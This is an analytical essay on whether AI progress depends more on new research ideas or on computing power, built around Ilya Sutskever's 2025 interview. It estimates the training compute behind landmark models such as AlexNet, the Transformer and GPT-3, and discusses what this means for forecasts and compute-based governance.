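# Research ideas versus compute: what drives AI progress, and what that means for forecasts and compute-based governance

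## The claim that AI is returning to an age of research

Since about 2012 most progress in artificial intelligence has come from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts by working through examples. Over that time developers have used far more computing power for each new system, and researchers have found better ways to design and train the systems. How much each has contributed to progress is disputed. The answer matters because forecasts, laws and export controls all assume that computing power is a good guide to what AI can do. Forecasters extrapolate from its growth, some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of it, and governments restrict the sale of the most capable chips.

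On 25 November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had been through an age of research and then an age of scaling, and was going back to research, "just with big computers" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Sutskever co-wrote the paper on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. He later co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs a startup, Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

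### Compute, training runs and scaling laws

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first sold for video games that suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers measure hardware speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. A chip that does $10^{15}$ FLOP per second does about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ in a day, so ten thousand of them running at full speed for a hundred days would do about $8.6 \times 10^{25}$.

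In a training run, the network makes a prediction, the computer measures the error and slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers to reduce it, and the cycle repeats many times. A language model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage. Pre-training means doing this over a large body of text. Post-training then shapes the model for tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the computer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model's training compute is the FLOP used in the run that produces the finished model. Developers also use experimental compute to test ideas, including those that fail, and inference compute to run the finished model. The published figure for a model usually covers only training compute.

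A scaling law is a measured formula that relates a model's error to its training compute, data and size. Researchers obtain one by training a series of models from small to large and fitting a curve to the errors. For pre-training the curve is close to a power law:

$$\text{error} \approx A \, C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, multiplying compute by 100 multiplies the error by $100^{-0.05}$, or about 0.79, which removes roughly a fifth of it. This improvement is dependable but takes a lot of compute. The error here is only in predicting words. Sutskever, in an earlier conversation with Patel in 2023, said he believed that better prediction does lead to better reasoning, but that the link is complicated.

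Better methods shift the curve by reaching the same error with less compute. If a new technique needs a third of the compute, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP that uses it is equivalent to $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the older method, so the technique's compute-equivalent gain is three. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, puts ideas and compute on one scale. It works poorly for an idea that makes possible something the old method could not achieve with any amount of compute, and Sutskever says he is looking for an idea of that sort.

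### Sutskever's periods and his reasons

Sutskever said that between 2012 and 2020 researchers mostly tinkered, trying one thing after another until something interesting happened. In his account, they then learned from the scaling laws and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that they could get a better model by increasing compute, data and network size together. Companies loved this approach, he said, because it was a very low-risk way to invest, unlike telling researchers to go away and come up with something. He dated this age of scaling roughly from 2020 to 2025. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the start of the new age of research to 2026.

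Sutskever argued that the recipe would stop working because pre-training needs text, and the supply is "very clearly finite". Developers can alter the recipe or turn to reinforcement learning, but they cannot keep scaling up every input in the same way. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference "for sure", but he did not think it would transform everything. He also said scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, to the point where there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

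These reasons rest on a complaint about the models themselves. Models in late 2025 did very well on hard tests, yet when a user asked for a bug fix, they could introduce a second bug and then fix that one by bringing back the first. Sutskever compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another practises for 100 hours, also does well, and goes on to have the better career. He suspected that developers were choosing training exercises with the published tests in mind, which would raise scores more than usefulness. In his view, the models lack generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

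Sutskever's comments on value functions show what kind of idea he has in mind. Reinforcement learning in its simple form grades only the finished answer, so a model that works through thousands of steps learns nothing until the end. A value function would estimate along the way whether things are going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that the last move was bad. Sutskever expected value functions to help, but said that anything you can do with one you can also do without, "just more slowly", so more compute can produce the same result. By contrast, he considered generalisation the fundamental problem.

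I would not take that distinction for granted, and a good deal hangs on it.

If enough compute can also fix poor generalisation, the missing idea is one more efficiency gain, and the developers with the most compute can manage without it. Otherwise, current methods will, as Sutskever put it, "go some distance and then peter out". He cites human learning as evidence that a better learning principle exists, but adds that human neurons may do more computing than most people think, which would make the problem harder.

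The division into ages of research and scaling simplifies the history. Patel pointed out that both experiments and frontier systems kept growing after AlexNet, throughout the first age of research. New ideas also arrived during the age of scaling. NVIDIA (2026), the leading maker of GPUs, credits Sutskever with spearheading the research that led to o1, the 2024 OpenAI model that made reasoning training famous. Sutskever seemed aware that the periods overlap. He said companies were already scaling reinforcement learning, perhaps with more compute than they gave to pre-training, though his source was what people say on Twitter. He found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether to call that scaling or just using one's resources.

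### The 2023 interview and Sutton's lesson

Sutskever talked differently in 2023, though the change is smaller than it looks. His remarks in that year's interview were milder than the title of the segment they appear in, "New ideas are overrated". When Patel asked how he divided his time, he answered that coming up with whole new ideas was "a modest part of the work". He said that understanding results mattered more: why a network behaved as it did, what might have gone wrong, and which experiment to run next. He added that new ideas took a lot of time too, and that he did not much like the framing. He called AlexNet "a new understanding of very old things". He already expected the data to run out one day. He thought the existing paradigm would go very far but was probably not quite the final form of artificial general intelligence.

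A different passage is harder to reconcile with his position in 2025. Patel asked how much later the deep learning revolution would have come without Sutskever, his former adviser Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers. Sutskever guessed maybe a year, and a modest number of years at most. He reasoned that GPUs would have kept improving, training would have become easier, and somebody would have tried it. On that account, growth in compute leads to the ideas.

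The classic statement of a similar view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then progress stalled. General methods that could use ever more computation, chiefly search and learning, overtook those programs. Sutton attributed this to the falling price of computation, which makes far more of it available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

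Sutton's argument is compatible with a need for new ideas, since search and learning are themselves ideas. He objected to building human knowledge into the machine, which Sutskever does not propose. Sutskever argued that people learn mathematics and coding well although evolution never prepared them for either, which suggests that people "might have just better machine learning, period". He wants a general method of that kind, and Sutton would have little reason to object. They differ over how much growth in compute will improve the methods already in use.

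### Three claims inside the slogan

"Back to the age of research" covers three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- Researchers can find new ideas with little compute.
- Researchers can prove and exploit new ideas with little compute.
- More compute, without new ideas, now brings little.

Sutskever uses historical examples to argue that discoveries can take little compute. He said AlexNet took two GPUs and the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind most of today's language models, took between 8 and 64. The compute used for landmark results is the right sort of evidence, but it is incomplete. The experiments in a published paper exclude the failures that came before them, and outsiders seldom learn how much compute those failures used. A list of famous successes also omits the ideas that took little compute and went nowhere, so it can show that a small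 amount of compute is sometimes enough, but not how often. It would help more to compare how many good ideas well-equipped and poorly equipped groups produce.

The claim that researchers can prove an idea with little compute is harder to defend, and Sutskever partly conceded this. He said some researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas, but their computers were too small to convince anyone. Patel objected that the Transformer did not become famous at once either, and that people adopted it as it held up at higher and higher levels of compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would tell which of fifty ideas was the next Transformer and which was brittle.

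Sutskever answered that SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Its rivals had raised much more, he said, but they spend heavily on inference, engineers, salespeople and product features, and they divide the remainder among many lines of work. Patel countered with public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI's entire funding at the time. Sutskever replied that the question is how a company uses its compute. He maintained that SSI had enough to convince itself and anyone else that its approach is right, but he granted that much more compute helps in building the absolutely best system.

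Convincing people that an idea works and using it to build the best system are separate tests, but the useful evidence for both is how the idea's advantage changes with scale. If a technique halves the compute needed in both small and large runs, a small laboratory can demonstrate its value. If the advantage appears only in large runs, or disappears in them, only the owners of large computers can find out. This difference matters a lot for limits on chips, because a country that can develop ideas with little compute but needs large amounts to benefit from them is still constrained.

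Sutskever's claim about the returns to more compute is weaker than his slogan implies, since he grants that more compute would make a difference "for sure." A clean test would train the same recipe at ten and then a hundred times the scale and try the results on work that people care about. Developers rarely do this in public, and they change the recipe and the scale together from one model to the next. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much of past progress came from compute and how much from algorithms. The returns to compute may also differ by training stage, because pre-training runs short of text, whereas reinforcement learning generates its own data as the model attempts problems.

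### The year since the interview

Sutskever's view has not persuaded the largest developers. NVIDIA's press release for its Rubin generation of chips quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying, "Intelligence scales with compute." The quote is weak evidence because it is a customer's endorsement in a supplier's announcement, but Altman clearly disagrees with Sutskever.

In October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that "in some ways" Sutskever had been early (Lambert, 2026). Coding agents, AI programs that write and run software largely on their own, have made research much easier, and Lambert expects good ideas to become worth more than good execution in software. This supports a slightly different argument from Sutskever's, because Sutskever had named both compute and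 engineering as the things that bring an idea to life, and Lambert's point concerns engineering. On compute, Lambert leans away from Sutskever's view. He expects much of the near-term progress to come from scaling inference compute with current tools, and he doubts that easier experimentation will make models "dramatically different in nature".

Sutskever's own company, SSI, has since decided to scale up its research. On 27 July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA announced an investment and a supply of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems that would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. The investment was about $5 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

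On one reading of the deal, which fits his account well, SSI found something promising with modest resources and now wants a large computer to exploit it. NVIDIA said it invested after "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research, so small experiments may have persuaded at least one knowledgeable outsider, although NVIDIA also sells the chips. On the other reading, SSI could not determine whether its ideas work at the scale it had. Either way, the purchase counts against the idea that a lab can exploit a new idea cheaply.

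Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right because SSI has published nothing. In August 2026, Globes reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, had said the company's first model was days away. It also reported speculation that the model would keep learning as it read, and that this design would reduce the advantage of scale. But by 25 November 2026, a year after the interview, SSI had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates a 40% chance that SSI will show the public nothing through 2028.

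SSI's silence is weak evidence against Sutskever, because he founded the company on a promise of no interim products and told Patel that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years off. His competitors' progress is a better test of his prediction that current methods will peter out, though he never said when that would begin. In a separate forecast from mid-November, FutureSearch (2026) cites rapid capability gains at Anthropic and OpenAI as a possible source of pressure on SSI to show its work.

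## How much compute landmark results used

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever cited four discoveries as having needed little compute. He said AlexNet used two GPUs and the Transformer 8 to 64, but gave no numbers for ResNet, a 2015 image-recognition network, or o1. The original papers support both figures, and the Transformer used fewer GPUs than the top of his range. But the teams behind AlexNet and the Transformer also used a lot of compute outside their main training runs, and other researchers have since used far more to turn such ideas into the systems people use.

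### The headline runs

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet on two GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, which took five to six days. A 2018 analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, converts such reports into FLOP by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed and the running time. Chips rarely reach their rating, so OpenAI usually assumed that they achieve about a third of it. For AlexNet, 5.5 days is about 475,000 seconds, and the sum is

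$$2 \times 1.58 \times 10^{12} \times 475{,}000 \times 0.33 \approx 5 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

Multiplying the operations per image by the number of images gives nearly the same answer. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

Two years later Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built a translation system in which one network reads a sentence and a second writes it out in another language. Training would have taken about a month on a single GPU, which processed about 1,700 words a second. Eight GPUs in one machine finished it in about ten days. OpenAI counted $7.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP for the run.

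*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced ResNet, which adds shortcuts around a network's layers so that much deeper networks can learn. OpenAI estimated that training a version with about 150 layers took roughly $10^{19}$ FLOP. One server with eight GPUs became the standard setup for reproducing ResNet, and *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) uses it as the baseline. In *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) list a training time of 29 hours for the smaller 50-layer version on eight P100s, which came out after the original paper.

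*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) trained its Transformers on one machine with eight P100s. The base model took 12 hours and $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, and the big model took 3.5 days and $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. OpenAI's figure for the same paper is about $7.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, a third of the paper's figure for the big model. The paper's figure is probably higher because it assumed each P100 performed 9.5 trillion operations per second, close to its full rating, while OpenAI normally assumed chips ran at a third of their rated speed.

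GPT-3 took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), nearly 14,000 times as much as the big Transformer. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates that the training, on NVIDIA V100 chips in Microsoft's cloud, consumed 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. Research on scaling laws takes compute of the same order. In the Chinchilla study of 2022, DeepMind researchers worked out how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. That study took $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk.

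DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, was built from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, so it took at least as much compute as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 with slower links between chips. If the chips ran at a third of their rated 1,000 trillion operations per second, that is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. This is a lot of compute, though Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar quality, took far more, at 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s.

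| Result | Hardware and training time | Compute (FLOP) | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012), one network | 2 GTX 580s, 5 to 6 days | $5 \times 10^{17}$ | OpenAI |
| Sequence-to-sequence learning (2014), one network | 8 GPUs, about 10 days | $7.3 \times 10^{18}$ | OpenAI |
| ResNet (2015), about 150 layers | Later baseline for 50 layers: 8 P100s, 29 hours | $10^{19}$ | OpenAI |
| Transformer (2017), big model | 8 P100s, 3.5 days | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | Vaswani and colleagues |
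| GPT-3 (2020), largest model | V100s in Microsoft's cloud, 1,287 MWh | $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022), whole study | Many models of different sizes | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ | Barnett |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), starting point for R1 | H800s, 2.788 million GPU-hours | about $3 \times 10^{24}$ | GPU-hours from Sanderson and colleagues |

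The last column matters because FLOP totals are "never directly measured, but always estimated" (*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, 2022), and researchers' methods vary widely. Two published figures for the Transformer differ by a factor of three, so differences of that size in the table mean little. The factor separating the 2017 and 2020 results is more than a thousand times larger.

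### Converting old GPUs into new ones

Sutskever said that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equated to about two of today's GPUs. The paper reports using eight P100s, well below that limit. Whether his conversion is right depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number.

Barnett rates the eight P100s at 84.8 TFLOP/s in total (a TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second), or 10.6 each. So for Sutskever's upper figure

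$$64 \times 10.6 \approx 680 \text{ TFLOP/s}$$

and Barnett counts an H100 as about 1,000. On these numbers the 64 GPUs come to two-thirds of one H100, and the eight that the team really used come to less than a tenth.

However, the P100 figure is for 32-bit arithmetic and the H100 figure is for 16-bit. A 16-bit number needs half the memory and much simpler circuits, and the H100 has special units for multiplying large blocks of them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 reaches only about 67 TFLOP/s. By that measure, 64 P100s equal ten H100s, and eight P100s equal a little more than one.

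A researcher who repeated the 2017 experiments now would train in 16 bits or fewer and expect a network about as good, so for practical purposes the smaller count is the right one. But someone first had to learn that lower precision is good enough. Two entries in Barnett's records cover the next step, down to 8 bits. A 2022 study used $5.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and a 2023 study used $1.1 \times 10^{23}$, both far more than the Transformer. Some of the reduction in the compute counted for old results therefore comes from later research that used more compute.

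The number of GPUs is also a poor measure of compute without the running time. Akiba and Suzuki trained the 50-layer ResNet on 1,024 P100s in 15 minutes, or 256 GPU-hours. The run on eight GPUs used 232 GPU-hours, so a single server trained the network with about the same compute as a supercomputer.

It also helps to compare each result with other work of its time. By that measure, AlexNet is a weaker example than Sutskever makes it, because its two GPUs were close to the frontier. Krizhevsky and colleagues described it as one of the largest convolutional networks to date (the kind of network then standard for images). They wrote that its size was limited by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train, and they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". OpenAI noted that few groups could train on many GPUs before 2014.

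The Transformer is a better example of a landmark result that used little compute. Vaswani's team worked at Google, which had far more compute available, but beat the best published translation systems with a single server. OpenAI roughly estimates that Google's production translation system of the time took $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, 300 times as much as the big Transformer run. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind unveiled in 2017, took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

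### The computing around the headline run

The winning entry in the 2012 image contest averaged the predictions of seven AlexNets. A single network got 18.2% of the images wrong, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. Averaging five networks reduced the error to 16.4%, and adding two that had first trained on a collection of 15 million images reduced it to 15.3%. The runner-up's error was 26.2%, so a single network would have won easily and the idea did not depend on the extra compute. But training five networks took five times the compute listed in the table, and the other two also trained on a dataset more than ten times as large.

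The 2014 translation system needed its extra runs to beat the conventional phrase-based system that Sutskever and colleagues used as their baseline. A single network scored 30.6 on BLEU, a scale that compares machine output with human translations, while the baseline scored 33.3. The headline score of 34.8 came from combining five networks. That result took about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, more than the big Transformer run three years later.

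Barnett estimated that training all the models in the Transformer paper, including the variants used to test which parts mattered, took $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. That may be low. The paper lists 18 variations on the base model, which at about 12 hours each on the same machine come to $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, not counting the main models. A total near $10^{20}$ FLOP seems more likely by the paper's own method of counting. An H100 at its rated speed would do that in a little over a day.

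None of these totals includes the attempts that the team left out of the paper. According to its contribution note, Niki Parmar designed and evaluated "countless model variants", and Llion Jones experimented with others. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) reports about four years of GPU time for follow-up work on tuning the Transformer for English-to-Czech translation. That is some fifty times the 28 GPU-days used to train the big Transformer, though the GPUs may have been faster or slower.

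Automated searches for better network designs could take far more compute than training a single model. OpenAI describes an early example that trained 12,800 small networks on 800 GPUs over 28 days. In 2019, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* put one search for an improved Transformer at 274,120 hours on the eight-P100 machine, against 84 hours to train the big model. That estimate assumes every step of the search used a full-sized model, so it is too high if the searchers used smaller substitutes. Even a tenth of it would be more than 300 times the big model's training time.

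If the unpublished experiments took a hundred times as much compute as the published ones, the Transformer would have needed $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP by Barnett's count. One H100 at its rated speed would take 46 days to do that, which a small university group could afford. The 2017 machine would have needed a year and a half, so only an organisation with many such machines, such as Google, could have done the work in reasonable time. This calculation supports Sutskever's view of the past, since a small laboratory with today's hardware could find the Transformer. It doesn't show whether ideas that researchers have yet to find will take as little compute.

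### Barnett's catalogue

A handful of famous cases isn't enough to show how the compute needed to develop new ideas changes over time. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their earlier versions. He chose innovations by use because a widely cited paper may contain an idea that no serious developer adopts. For each one, he worked out the compute used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

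The list is more varied than Sutskever's. It ranges from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP for byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into fragments, to $3.85 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for a 2024 Meta method that trains models to predict several words at once. The Meta method used more compute than GPT-3's training run. Rotary position embedding, a now standard way of encoding each word's position in a passage, took about $10^{20}$ FLOP. Universities produced seven of the 36 entries on the list.

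Nine of the 36, a quarter, took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these are ways to arrange the same mathematics more efficiently across many chips. Testing them doesn't require training a model, because the result is identical by construction and a few steps are enough to time it, but it does require the chips. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's memory among GPUs, needed 50,000 TFLOP/s, or about fifty H100s. An NVIDIA method for splitting a large model three ways has the largest hardware figure in the catalogue, at 479,232 TFLOP/s. Even that looks too low, because it corresponds to about 1,536 A100s (the generation before the H100), while *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports tests on 3,072. So "little compute" can mean few operations or a small machine, and ideas that let developers use large clusters can need few operations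 but many chips.

The compute required by innovations that used more than negligible FLOP grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). A dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing speed each year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips. Some of the hardware growth comes from a change in arithmetic, since Barnett's figures are 32-bit for the older chips and 16-bit for the newer ones. Correcting for this would lower the rate somewhat but not remove the trend.

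These rates can support either side. If ideas took little compute to develop, the compute behind successful ones should not have more than doubled every year. But the training compute of notable models grew faster, by about 4.1-fold a year according to the estimate used in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). If both rates held for seven years, the experiments behind adopted ideas became about thirty times smaller relative to the notable models of the time. A laboratory needed more compute each year to contribute, but a shrinking share of what the leaders had. This is close to Sutskever's claim that research needs some compute but not the largest amount ever.

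Extending the trends to 2028, Barnett projects that the median innovation would need $10^{24}$ FLOP and $10^6$ TFLOP/s, about a thousand H100s running for twelve days at their rated speed. That is still 10 to 100 times less compute than the frontier training runs of 2025 used. SSI could easily afford it, though most universities could not.

That projection covers the compute for only one published success, however. Patel had asked how SSI would sort fifty ideas, and fifty tests at this size would take $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, as much as a 2025 frontier model. A sensible laboratory would drop most of the ideas after smaller runs, and how little compute this takes depends on whether small runs reliably show which ideas will fail.

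Barnett notes that his numbers leave out failed experiments, so they are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The work itself may have required less, because researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped bad ones sooner. His sources also exclude closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the largest experiments take place. Developers also tend to cite their own colleagues. For example, DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 innovations listed for its model. Barnett concludes that capping each actor's compute, even at eight H100s, would have blocked only about half the innovations on his list.

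The work in the five DeepSeek entries used $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in total, about a sixth of the estimate for training V3 itself. This gives a rough idea of how much experimentation goes into a finished model, but it counts only published work that succeeded.

### Finding an idea and proving it

Sutskever conceded to Patel that the Transformer won acceptance only as it was scaled up, but he argued that labs now have so much compute that proving an idea may not need much more. If you are doing something different, he asked, "do you really need the absolute maximal scale to prove it?" He said compute becomes a big differentiator when everyone works within the same paradigm.

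The exchange doesn't distinguish between discovering an idea and validating it, which can require very different amounts of compute. Discovering an idea means getting the first good evidence that it works. Validating it means showing that it still works at the size where somebody would use it. There was already strong evidence for the Transformer in 2017. It beat the best English-to-German translation systems, including averages of several networks, by more than two BLEU points. With little tuning and only 40,000 training sentences, it also outperformed all but one of the earlier systems at parsing English grammar under the same conditions. But experiments on eight GPUs could not show that the same design would keep improving through a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

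Barnett's records include a few ideas at two different stages, which show more directly how much compute validation takes. Mixture of experts is a design that sends each word through only a few of a model's many sub-networks. The 2017 version, which the Transformer paper lists as a rival, took $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP for English-to-French translation. DeepSeek's 2024 version, with the changes that made the design work in its large language models, took $1.19 \times 10^{23}$, about a thousand times as much. The two studies of 8-bit training were a year apart, and the second took twenty times as much compute as the first. When DeepSeek adopted a method for teaching models to fill gaps in the middle of a text, it used $8.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to retest it, more than OpenAI had used in the original study.

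Some ideas cannot be developed with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. The Transformer needed eight GPUs, but the Chinchilla rule took a third of GPT-3's compute because finding it required evidence of how training behaves at large scale.

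Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, made the strongest general claim of this kind. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he examined whether AI systems doing AI research could set off rapid progress without more hardware, and concluded that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If he is right, Sutskever's examples are misleading even where their numbers are correct.

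The article is based on a study by Sanderson, Josephson and colleagues. They divided innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help little at small scale and a lot at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale. Using published results, they classed the Transformer, mixture of experts and two changes to the attention mechanism (the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others) as compute-dependent. They classed rotary position embedding and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, as compute-independent. The compute-dependent innovations produced much larger gains.

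They then trained small language models of two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million adjustable numbers, and switched the innovations on one at a time. The measure was the compute-equivalent gain, in which 1 means no change from the plain model:

| Innovation | Class | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
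| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, as the theory predicts. But neither helped at either size, and the larger model was only about twice as big, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at a thousand times the scale. Multi-query attention is also an odd choice for this test, because its purpose is to save memory when a finished model is answering users, and the experiment measured training. The supposedly scale-free methods lost a good part of their advantage between the two sizes, so the classes are less distinct than their labels suggest.

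The bigger problem is that the study does not show that researchers needed scale to find the important ideas. Its estimate of the Transformer's gain, 20- to 50-fold, comes from runs that Vaswani's team did on one server. Sanderson and colleagues say that mixture of experts had already proved useful in small models, and that compute-dependent ideas may "often be first identified during smaller-scale experiments". The evidence better supports a narrower claim than the one in Josephson's article: researchers need large compute to learn how much the most valuable ideas help.

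A laboratory like SSI therefore needs to know how well small results predict large ones. If an idea's benefit grows steadily with scale, researchers may still spot it easily by training a series of smaller models and extending the curve. OpenAI trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 alongside the main model, using about $4.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in total, a seventh of what the main model took. That is a reasonable amount of compute for checking a trend up to 13 billion parameters, but it is at least 400 times what all the models in the Transformer paper took together.

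Small experiments also have a minimum useful size. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* tested designs for a model of more than 100 billion parameters on models with 1.3 billion. The test models could hardly have been smaller, because they had to score reliably above chance on tasks they had not been trained for. Below that size, even a talented researcher could not tell whether an idea affects such abilities.

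Sutskever's appeal to "something different" is partly persuasive, because a new method that makes a large difference, as the Transformer did, will be detectable in a small experiment despite the noise, while an improvement of a few per cent to an existing method may need many large runs to detect. A company looking for one large effect can therefore use less compute than one refining a mature system. But Sutskever's own target is generalisation, which tends to need a capable model to measure.

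All these compute figures are for pre-training or for the simpler networks that came before it. Barnett left out post-training, supposing in 2025 that experiments on it might need less compute because post-training itself generally took much less. He warned that this might change as developers put more into reinforcement learning. Sutskever gave a reason to expect that change. A reinforcement-learning run has to generate very long attempts at each problem, which takes a lot of compute, and the model learns relatively little from each attempt. So o1, whose reasoning training brought large gains in mathematics and coding, would be the most useful of his four examples for judging research today, but he said only that "you could argue" it was not the most compute-heavy thing in the world.

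## How fast algorithms improve and how that is measured

To measure how much ideas in general have added to AI progress, researchers estimate how quickly better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The compute behind a single landmark result isn't enough, because it shows only what it took to find one idea. Estimates of the reduction range from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because researchers use the same name for different quantities.

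### Effective compute as a residual

Written as a formula, effective compute is

$$E = A \times C$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the efficiency of the methods relative to some starting year, so $E$ is the compute that the starting year's methods would have needed to reach the same performance.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, explained the idea with a thought experiment in which the methods of 2012 are scaled up, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until they match the systems of 2018. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers have to infer $A$. They measure how capability grew, use a scaling law to work out how much of the growth compute explains, and credit the rest to $A$. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to total factor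 productivity, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more labour or machinery.

Because $A$ is calculated as a residual, any error in the quantities used to calculate it becomes an error in $A$. Suppose the methods of 2020 would need $10^{25}$ FLOP to reach a result that a 2024 model reached with $10^{24}$. Then $A$ has grown tenfold in four years, or about 1.8-fold a year. If the 2024 model actually used $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, $A$ grew only about 1.35-fold a year. Errors of that size are common because developers seldom publish their compute.

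Algorithmic progress can also be measured in two directions. Anson Ho, a researcher at the AI forecasting institute Epoch AI, asked in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) whether to count the extra compute that old methods need to match new results, or the compute that new methods save in matching old results. The two measures agree only if an improvement is equally large at every scale, and some important improvements are not.

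### Retraining to a fixed target

The most direct method is to choose an old result and see how little compute can reproduce it. Hernandez and Brown trained an AlexNet, which got 79.1% of test images right within five guesses. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each used to match it. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass, so it used a 44th of the compute. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11-fold gain over the seven years between the two designs.

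The method needs no scaling law because every network in this comparison reached the target. But the result depends on small choices. If Hernandez and Brown had stopped AlexNet after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, when it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy, the gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment to a network often raised a later network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

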